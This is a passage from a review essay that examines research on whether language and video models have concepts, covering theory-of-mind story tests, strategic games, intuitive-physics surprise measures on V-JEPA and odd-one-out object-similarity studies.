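Ullman (2023) had already replied to Kosinski's first version in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman took one story of each kind and made small changes that should have changed the answer. Davinci-003, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, kept giving the answer to the original story.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability the model gave it |
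|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
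| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

The model's answers also depended on details of the prompt unrelated to belief. Ullman tried a second prompt with the transparent bag, in which Sam is delighted to find the bag because she loves eating what is in it. This time popcorn, the right answer, was likelier than chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported chocolate for this prompt too, but then found that an accidental extra space before one sentence had caused that result.

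Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a good average. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because a general method for multiplying would have worked on the larger numbers too. Kosinski replies that eight altered stories drawn from two of his 40 tasks cannot show how often a model fails.

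Kosinski's story about the cousin is almost the same as Ullman's story about the friend, and he ran controls like it on every task. With these controls, davinci-003's score fell from 60% to 20%, which suggests that Ullman had not merely picked unlucky examples. GPT-4's score fell much less, so a conclusion about one model need not hold for its successor.

### A wider battery and its human sample

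A larger study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), used five kinds of test, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about misdirection and other complex mental states, and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. The researchers ran each test 15 times on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, and compared the results with those of 250 people. Follow-up experiments brought the human sample to 1,907.

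People and models both scored almost perfectly on the ordinary false-belief stories, so that test could not distinguish them. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the complex stories but worse on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, did better than people on faux pas, so ranking the models by that test alone would have put them in the wrong order.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 answers from the GPT models were that the speaker did know.

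Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to work out what Lisa knew, it might have found several possibilities without ranking them, or it might have ranked them correctly but been too cautious to commit to an answer. They changed the question to ask whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, as the last explanation predicts. It had the competence, but its performance on the original question didn't show it.

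However, a model could get a perfect score on the faux pas test by always answering that the speaker didn't know, because that is the correct answer for every story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of six new stories, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction with the evidence, and it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases. LLaMA2-70B answered no differently when the speaker seemed to know than when the story gave no indication, so its high score on the original test had come from a bias towards attributing ignorance. It also said that someone had made an offensive remark in every version, including those where nobody had.

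### Do the altered stories test belief?

Kosinski also objected that a model could fail Ullman's story about a transparent bag because it lacks the concept of transparency, even if it understands belief. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept the general point, although Ullman himself wrote the altered stories. They warn that when researchers make test stories harder, they add demands unrelated to theory of mind, such as keeping track of more people or reasoning about physical materials.

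Writing a scene down can also change what it seems to mean. A child watching puppets sees one of them look at a label, but a reader assumes that the author mentioned the label for a reason and may infer that the character relies on it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story which adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. Both facts would be obvious in real life, but stating them suggests that Sam has only the label to rely on.

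An excuse of this kind must meet Millière and Rathkopf's two requirements, that the extra demand lowers performance and that it is independent of the ability being tested. There is some evidence that the altered stories meet the first. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Since adults have the concept of belief, something else in those stories must have caused their failures. But the models did significantly worse than the people, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the stories' difficulty explains all of the models' failure only if the same demands are harder for models.

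The second requirement is more doubtful in the case of the transparent bag. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed that story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference is partly about containers, but Ullman's story had already said that the plastic lets you see what is inside, so the model only had to infer what Sam believes from what she can see. Understanding that people come to believe what they see is arguably part of having the concept of belief, so a model that cannot make this inference has failed at something relevant to whether it has the concept.

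Transparency also doesn't affect the question about Mark, who should know where he put the cat. But that story is flawed because it ends by saying that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away, which could suggest that someone moved the cat again after Mark left. This may be why the model was less consistent about where Mark would look, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box. Researchers therefore have to assess the objection about extra demands story by story, and it weakens some of Ullman's results more than others.

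### Three questions about one story

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by leaving the story alone and changing the question. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used language models to write 3,600 two-sentence stories about everyday situations and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Nothing in the story mentions what Mary sees, notices or thinks. Gu and colleagues then asked three separate questions:

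- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

All three answers depend on the fact that Mary can't see into the can. The last two test whether a model can put this to use in predicting and judging what she does, which is the first of the four tests of flexible knowledge. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. These are the scores of 8 of the 21 models, as percentages:

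| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 was wrong about what the person knew in 1.5% of the stories and wrong about what she would do in 35.6%. So in at least 34.1% of the stories, or about 390, it was right about what she knew but wrong about what she would do. Difficulty in understanding cans or supermarkets can't explain these cases, because the model had understood enough to answer that she didn't know.

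Many of the judgement scores are well below 50%, which rules out guessing. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10%, so it called the person's behaviour unreasonable in about nine stories out of ten. This would be expected if the model judged the purchase by the mould, which the story mentions but Mary doesn't know about. Gu and colleagues give an example of GPT-4o making the same mistake. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Told to think step by step, GPT-4o produced a response that considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

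The scores on the first question may overstate the models' ability. As in the original faux pas test, the person never knows the crucial fact, so a model biased towards attributing ignorance will do well. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 91.8% on this question and only 22.1% on the next. A fairer test would include matching stories in which the can is transparent or someone has warned Mary. The question about reasonableness is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is a bad outcome whatever Mary knew. However, Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

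A further experiment suggests that the stronger models' answers about knowledge reflected more than a bias. Gu and colleagues repeated the later questions, this time including the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised the scores only to 69% and 27%. So Claude could reason from the fact that Mary was unaware when the prompt included it, but often did not use that fact when the prompt left it out. This falls short of Camp's requirement that a thinker be able to use a concept when nothing present prompts the thought.

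Llama-3.1-405B had a further problem. The same reminder raised its score for predicting behaviour from 58% to 90%, but its score for judgement only from 10% to 26%. Even when the prompt stated that Mary was unaware, the model usually failed to conclude that she had acted reasonably. The two models' judgement scores were similarly low without the reminder, so this difference between them only appeared when it was added.

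### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about these results comes from an ambiguity in what it means to "have" a theory of mind. Suppose a person sees an action A and uses a mental process f to attribute a mental state M to whoever performed it. Given a description of the same action, a model uses a process f′ to produce M′. Having a theory of mind could mean that the model's answer matches the person's (M = M′) or that its process does (f = f′). Researchers who credit models with theory of mind have mostly shown that the answers match, while their critics have mostly used altered stories to argue that the processes differ, so both groups can be right.

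A matching answer can come from a process that has nothing to do with minds. Hu and colleagues imagine that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might use only the fact that forks are usually in kitchens to predict that Anne will look there. They also describe a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own head. This result would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals.

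The classic theory of the human process is that people have a rough model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and run it backwards to get from an action to its likely cause. Some psychologists express this with Bayes' rule:

chance of a belief given an action ∝ chance of the action given that belief × prior chance of the belief

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Anne thinks her fork is in the kitchen and a 20% chance that she thinks it is in the bedroom. She then goes straight to the bedroom to fetch it. If she would do this 5% of the time with the first belief and 90% with the second, multiplying each belief's probability by the chance of this action gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that she thinks the fork is in the bedroom is now 0.18 ÷ (0.04 + 0.18), or 82%. Hu and colleagues note that this is only one proposal for how people infer beliefs. People may instead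 imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer mental states directly from visible features.

Hu and colleagues want evaluations to focus on the process, and recommend tests that change the situation but keep the principle the same. One benchmark trains a model on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then tests it on scenes in which the character can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. They also warn about "training away", in which a company adds published test items to its training data and the model can learn those items without getting better at anything else. Ullman's eight stories have been public since 2023, so a pass by a current model would be little evidence either way.

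Requiring f = f′ is too strict, though, for deciding whether a system has the concept of belief, because a machine could have the concept and still work out people's beliefs differently from us. Testing for M = M′ on a single kind of story is too weak, because it doesn't show whether the system uses the same information about a person's beliefs in many different answers. SimpleToM tests this directly, without assuming anything about how people work out each other's beliefs. Evidence from inside the models would also help. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Jamali and colleagues, who found information about true and false beliefs in models' internal activity, but finding such information does not show that a model uses it.

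### Predicting others and adapting to them

All of these tests ask about characters in a story, whereas people mostly use their understanding of others to decide what to do themselves. Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that agent). A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will choose rock but then fails to choose paper has only the literal kind. Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind.

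Games can measure both. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of several language models, carried out between August and October 2025. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer program plays the employer and chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by anticipating the employer, but the employer also adapts to the employee.

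GPT-5 did about as well as people, who averaged a payoff of 0.55 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 and chose to work in only 5% of rounds, compared with 34% for people. When Sohail and colleagues made it predict the employer's choice before each move, it averaged 0.56. A higher payoff is weak evidence that a player understands its opponent, because the same procedure also helped DeepSeek, whose predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Even poor predictions made the models vary their choices, which probably raised their payoffs because an employee who almost always shirks is easy to catch.

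The other game, rock-paper-scissors, is a better test because the researchers varied how the opponent reasoned. A level-0 opponent ignores the player's reasoning. A level-1 opponent might notice that the player favours rock and choose paper, so the best reply is scissors. A level-2 opponent assumes the player is watching the opponent's moves. If it has favoured rock lately, it expects the player to choose paper and chooses scissors, so the best reply is rock. No single habit beats all three, so a good player has to work out which kind it faces. Sohail and colleagues relabelled the moves J, Q and Z for the language models so that familiar associations with the words could not help.

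GPT-5 outscored people against every opponent. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the sequence of choices. They estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one level above its opponent, which is the correct level, and that people clearly did this only against the simplest opponent.

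The fitted model that best described people's choices assumes that a player keeps revising an estimate of the opponent's level. It also best described DeepSeek, which played much worse than people, while a different model best described GPT-5, which played better. By this measure, DeepSeek resembled people in process but not in performance. GPT-5 may differ from people less than this suggests, because the human model fitted its choices equally well and ranked lower only because of a penalty for complexity. A formula can also fit a series of moves without describing the computation that produced them.

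GPT-5 was tested on both SimpleToM and the games. It adapted to opponents better than people did, but in most of the SimpleToM stories it called a person unreasonable for acting on what she knew. The games consist only of another player's choices, with feedback after every round. In the stories, nothing draws attention to what Mary knows, and the mould is more conspicuous. If this explains the difference, GPT-5 understood other agents' reasoning well but failed to apply that understanding in some tasks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later versions may not have the same gap. Finding out would require new stories, including some in which Mary knows about the mould.

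## Case: hidden and solid objects in video models

People expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to still be there, and they don't expect it to roll through the wall. Psychologists test infants for such expectations with a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant two closely matched events, only one of which is possible, and time how long the infant looks at each. For example, a ball rolls off a table and hovers in mid-air, or it stops just before the edge. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that infants look longer at many of the events that adults find surprising, including floating objects. The method doesn't require words or skilled movement, so researchers can adapt it to a computer model that has only processed video. The model predicts how a clip will continue, and researchers measure its prediction error instead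 of looking time.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) define several of these expectations. Object permanence means that objects do not appear from nowhere or vanish, and that they continue to exist when hidden. Continuity means that objects move along unbroken paths, without jumping. Solidity means that objects cannot overlap or pass through each other. Tests that use a screen can't always separate these expectations, because a ball that seems to have gone through a hidden wall might instead have jumped past it.

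### From prediction error to a score

In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues published a set of test clips called Physical Concepts and PLATO, a model that learned physical expectations from video. PLATO received each scene already divided into objects, and its success depended heavily on this division. Garrido and colleagues asked whether a general video model could learn such expectations without it.

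They tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta. Its developers trained it by hiding parts of ordinary videos, such as cookery tutorials, and having it predict what belonged there. It does not predict the missing pixels. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers, and a second, the predictor, uses the numbers for the visible parts to predict the numbers for the hidden parts. The model can therefore leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of ripples on water. Garrido and colleagues measured its surprise at a clip in four steps:

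1. The encoder processes the first few frames of a short window of 16 or 32 frames.
2. The predictor predicts the encoding of the remaining frames.
3. The encoder processes what actually happened, and the researchers measure the distance between the predicted numbers and the actual ones.
4. They move the window along by two frames, repeat the process to the end of the clip and average the results.

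The model scores a point if the impossible clip of a pair has the higher average, so guessing would give 50%.

In one set of clips about object permanence, the possible clips had an average surprise score of 0.560, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Impossible clips scored only 0.008 higher on average than their possible partners. Ordinary differences between scenes changed the score more than a vanishing object did, so the violation was clear only when comparing clips that were otherwise the same.

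### V-JEPA's scores

The main version of V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses videos of real objects.

Flaws in the clips can give away the answer, so Garrido and colleagues also scored 20 untrained networks, whose settings were still random. An untrained network has learned nothing about objects, so anything it scores reliably above 50% comes from the clips. These are the mean scores for a smaller version of V-JEPA, as percentages:

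| Property | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Support (objects fall if nothing is under them) | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
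| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on the solidity tests in either GRASP or InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab result is uninformative because the right answer depends on an earlier clip that shows whether a container has an opening cut in it, and V-JEPA could not retain that clip. GRASP does not have this problem, although Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA receives too few frames per second to follow contact between objects. These results are good evidence that V-JEPA's predictions depend on objects persisting, but almost no evidence that they depend on objects being solid.

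VideoMAEv2, which learns in a similar way but predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Two multimodal language models that accept video as well as text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did little better. These models produce only text, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Qwen2-VL gave the two answers almost equal probability. Gemini didn't choose a clip in 10% to 15% of cases, for instance because it called both plausible, and the researchers counted these cases as errors.

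Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned encoding is enough for a system to acquire some intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. V-JEPA scored above 70% on every IntPhys property even when trained on only 128 hours of video. The comparison with language models is weaker evidence, because the researchers changed the test as well as the model, and a model might have learned how objects behave but be bad at comparing two videos in one prompt. The case is also the best argument for measuring surprise, since V-JEPA cannot answer questions about what it has learned. It could not have memorised the answers either, because nobody had trained it to label clips as possible or impossible.

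### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 videos that are more realistic than those in the original IntPhys. Many have a moving camera, and objects stay out of sight for longer. As in the original, each scene comes as four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and if there is no brick, it should carry on. The four clips show both outcomes with and without the brick, so each outcome is possible once and impossible once. A model whose error was higher whenever the ball changed course would get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, and would score 50%.

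| | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B (generates video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers questions) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

People did far better than the video predictors, although their task was harder. After watching ten examples of possible events, they rated each clip without a matching clip to compare it with. For most models, Bordes and colleagues also reported the best of about a dozen runs on the main set.

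The researchers think limited memory explains part of the drop in performance from the first IntPhys, because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at once and these clips last about ten. By Millière and Rathkopf's requirement of independence, limited memory is a reasonable excuse for failing a test of whether a ball can pass through a brick. It is a weak excuse for failing a test of object permanence, because that ability consists mostly of keeping track of things that are out of sight.

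A model with a low score may still hold relevant information internally. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that a probe that could compare different moments in a clip scored 78% on IntPhys 2 when applied to V-JEPA 2's internal activity, and 76% when applied to that of VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. Both scores fell by about 24 points when the researchers shuffled the frames, so the probes relied partly on the order of events. However, a probe this complex can itself learn part of the task, and simple linear probes scored only 41% and 35%.

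### What else raises prediction error

A clip can be hard to predict even when the event it shows is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on simulated clips of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or fell past it. Falling through the platform and stopping over the hole are impossible, so these outcomes should be the surprising ones. However, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, even though stopping on the platform is possible.

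This resembles the devaluation experiments with rats. The researchers changed one premise, whether anything was under the ball, and the response that depended on it should have reversed but did not. They also looked for a single error threshold above which to call a clip impossible. The best threshold they could fit on separate scenes was right 54% of the time and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips.

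Hristov and colleagues also ran controls that changed how a clip looked without changing its physics. Repeating a single frame for the length of a clip usually gave a higher error than the original, even though nothing happened in the repeated version. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that another model's error rose when objects suddenly jumped to random places, but Hristov and colleagues found that this model's error also rose when colours changed. However, a sudden colour change is an ambiguous control, because real objects don't normally change colour suddenly either.

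None of this accounts for V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys, because the four-clip design already cancels out any preference for one kind of movement. Hristov and colleagues also used only one family of simulated scenes. But their results show that a high error on a single clip, or a difference within a single pair, is poor evidence of physical knowledge.

Researchers can also check where the error rises. If it rises because an object has vanished, it should rise where the object was. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the relevant part of each clip and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. One model they tested was a V-JEPA trained for *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) on footage from cameras worn by small children. It scored about 80% on continuity by the usual measure but only 54% when Xu and Cai counted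 the marked area alone, so most of its success came from error elsewhere in the picture. A larger V-JEPA, trained on two million videos, rose from 68% to 73%. The check therefore counts against the first model and in favour of the second, even though the first scored higher by the usual measure.

### The same dispute about infants

Psychologists disagree about looking time for similar reasons. In the study by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, infants first watched the screen swing through a half-circle until they lost interest. The impossible event repeated that movement, while the possible event showed a new one, in which the screen stopped at the hidden box. So a preference for novelty would have made infants look longer at the possible event. The researchers also ran a control with the box beside the screen, where it could not block the swing. The results supported their interpretation.

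Critics reply that infants sometimes prefer what is familiar, and that the number of warm-up trials can shift their preference toward either familiar or new things. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* describes this problem and measures infants' pupil size instead of looking time. It reports a response to violations of object permanence at 18 months but not at 10, whereas some looking studies had found evidence of object permanence at three months.

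*Investigating looking and social looking measures* tests the novelty explanation. Some infants saw an object turn into a different one, which is impossible, and others saw a new object. Looking time increased by about the same amount in both groups. The infants who saw the impossible change also glanced at other people more often, and the paper proposes these social looks as a better sign of violated expectation. The result shows that researchers cannot distinguish violated expectation from novelty by looking time alone, though it does not show that every looking study has measured novelty.

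Defenders of the method have mostly answered such doubts by matching the events more closely, while critics have mostly added groups that see something new but possible. Research on video models needs both controls. The four-clip design is a form of matching, and the still frames and altered colours serve as the novelty groups. Researchers can also score an untrained copy of the network, a check that has no equivalent for infants.

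### Whether the prediction includes the hidden object

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for object permanence in the content of V-JEPA 2's predictions. They made pairs of clips in which a ball moves along a strip of the picture, and at a set moment they hid the strip from the model. The two clips were identical outside the strip, but inside it the ball kept moving in one and disappeared in the other. They then compared the model's prediction for the hidden strip with both versions to see which it resembled more.

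Just after the ball went out of sight, the model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was 0%. The model did better with a stationary ball, averaging 41% of scenes, but copying the last visible frames would have scored about 97%.

When a box closed over the ball, a probe could identify the box's contents from the encoder's activity with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. The predictor hardly used this information, however. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second. Yet this version of V-JEPA 2 scored 84% on IntPhys.

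Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor further on simulated balls in boxes. Its predictions now placed the ball in the box in every scene, and its IntPhys score rose to 93%. The score also rose, to 89%, when the training scenes instead showed every object jumping to a random position in each frame. Such scenes cannot teach a model that objects persist, so a better IntPhys score does not by itself show a better grasp of object permanence.

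The finding is limited to simulated scenes, and it depended on how much of the picture the model received. When the researchers hid 90% of the surrounding picture, as V-JEPA 2's developers do in training, one of the three model sizes kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds.

### From expecting to using

Even a well-controlled surprise score would not show whether V-JEPA can use the expectation for anything else. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts a similar gap in infants, whose looking reveals expectations before their searching does. The gap is wider for V-JEPA. When an infant looks longer, something in the infant has registered the mismatch and changed what the infant does, whereas in the V-JEPA tests the researchers calculated the mismatch and the model did not use it.

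The original V-JEPA could not have used its predictions for planning, because they cannot take actions into account. A planner has to predict what would follow from each available action and compare the results. Some newer video models do accept actions, and Hristov and colleagues found that three of them predicted worse when given the wrong action, so their predictions depend on the action, as planning requires.

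Other models generate video, so researchers can ask them to show what will happen next. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just short of the tipping point on a table edge and a box just past it. A model had to get both right, so guessing would give 25%. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. Scores can fall below chance because a model that generates the same outcome for both pictures scores zero. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best model's score rose to 73.7%, so difficulty in drawing the event explains only part of the failure.

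The pictures contained the necessary information. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model that answers in words, changed its answer in 61% of cases when the object crossed the tipping point and in 15% when it moved the same distance without crossing it. The video generators changed their outcomes about equally often either way. In Garrido and colleagues' comparison, the question-answering models had done worse than the video predictor. Part of this reversal may reflect a year and a half of progress in language models, but the models also had to do different things in the two tests.

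Video generators, too, make mistakes with hidden objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a clip in which three balls pass behind a screen. In Gemini Omni Flash's version, four balls come out.

Garrido and colleagues measured surprise in different models from these generators, so the two sets of results can't show that one system has an expectation it cannot use. To test that, researchers would have to give both tasks to the same system. They could record its prediction error when a hidden object vanishes, then have it fetch an object from behind a screen, a task others already give to agents in virtual arenas.

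## Case: everyday objects and their similarities

Tests of belief and of solid objects have right answers, but psychologists also study concepts through judgements that don't, such as how alike two things are. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice depends on which objects appear together. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, point out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but pair the milk with wine if the third object is wine. A single choice reveals little, but from many choices researchers can work out which properties people seem to use to compare objects.

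### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues used 1,854 everyday objects, from aardvark to zucchini. Their method gives each object a list of numbers, none of them below zero. Each position in the list is a dimension, which stands for some property, and the number is how strongly the object has that property. To get the similarity of two objects, the method multiplies their numbers in each dimension and adds up the results, which mathematicians call the dot product. Here is an invented example with only two dimensions:

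| | Red | Good for throwing |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 |

The tomato and the lipstick have a similarity of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The tomato and the rock have a similarity of 1, and the lipstick and the rock have 0. A formula turns these into chances:

chance that a pair is judged most alike = exp(similarity of that pair) ÷ sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs

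Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, so the chance of pairing the tomato with the lipstick is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. The method therefore predicts that 67% of people will leave out the rock, 24% the lipstick and 9% the tomato.

Researchers know the choices and need to find the numbers. A program starts with random lists and adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large numbers that pushes most of them to zero. Zheng and colleagues had 1.45 million judgements, covering about 0.1% of the possible sets of three. They started with 90 dimensions and kept 49 after discarding those that were nearly empty. Researchers name each dimension only after this, by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

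The ban on negative numbers and the penalty affect what the dimensions mean. Without them, someone could rotate all the lists together, like turning a map, without changing any dot product or predicted choice, but each dimension would then stand for something else. The two constraints favour a version that people can interpret, though they don't completely determine it. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit from other random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which about 39 closely matched between any two fits.

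The fitted lists correctly predicted 63.7% of choices on new sets of three, compared with 33% for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, even always predicting the most popular answer would have been correct only 67.3% of the time.

The collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). A widely used fit to the larger collection has 66 dimensions. However, *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports that another method did almost as well with 35, predicting 63.97% of choices compared with 64.12%. The choices are therefore much better evidence of how similar the objects are than of how many properties people use to compare them.

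### Language models as participants

Du and colleagues gave the task to language models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements about the same 1,854 objects, comparing people with ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. They fitted 66 dimensions to each. The models' dimensions were highly interpretable and included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". They agreed strongly with the dimensions fitted to people's choices and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces and places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' news item about the study, *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop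 Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), adds that models trained on pictures as well as text matched people's choices better.

The shared figure of 66 dimensions is weak evidence of similarity, because the number depends on the method. The dimensions' names can also be ambiguous. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for the 66 human dimensions. Some are clear, such as "red" and "tubular", but one is "wood-related or brown". Most wooden things are brown, so researchers can't tell from the highest-scoring photographs which property matters.

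Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) show in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* how misleading a dimension's name can be. They studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It cannot follow instructions, so they calculated its choices from its internal activity, counting the two photographs with the most similar activity as the pair it chose. They fitted 70 dimensions to the network's choices and 68 to people's. Many of the network's dimensions had obvious names, and the names passed several checks. For example, when the researchers changed the colour, shape or background of a picture, its scores on the dimensions mostly changed as expected from the names.

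The names seemed less accurate when the network's dimensions were compared directly with the human ones. People and the network both seemed to have a dimension for animals, but some animals that scored high on the human dimension scored very low on the network's, where cages and mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to find out which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions, with people relying more on what things are and the network more on how they look. Researchers studying theory of mind are likewise divided over whether matching answers show matching processes. VGG-16 is much simpler than the models Du and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't show that those models' dimensions have the same flaw, but a strong overall correlation can't rule it out.

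### Finding a word from its description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked at internal activity instead of choices. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it described. They then added a new description and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They used the activity in the second-to-last layer at this last arrow as the model's representation of the object. Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of a single word such as "bat".

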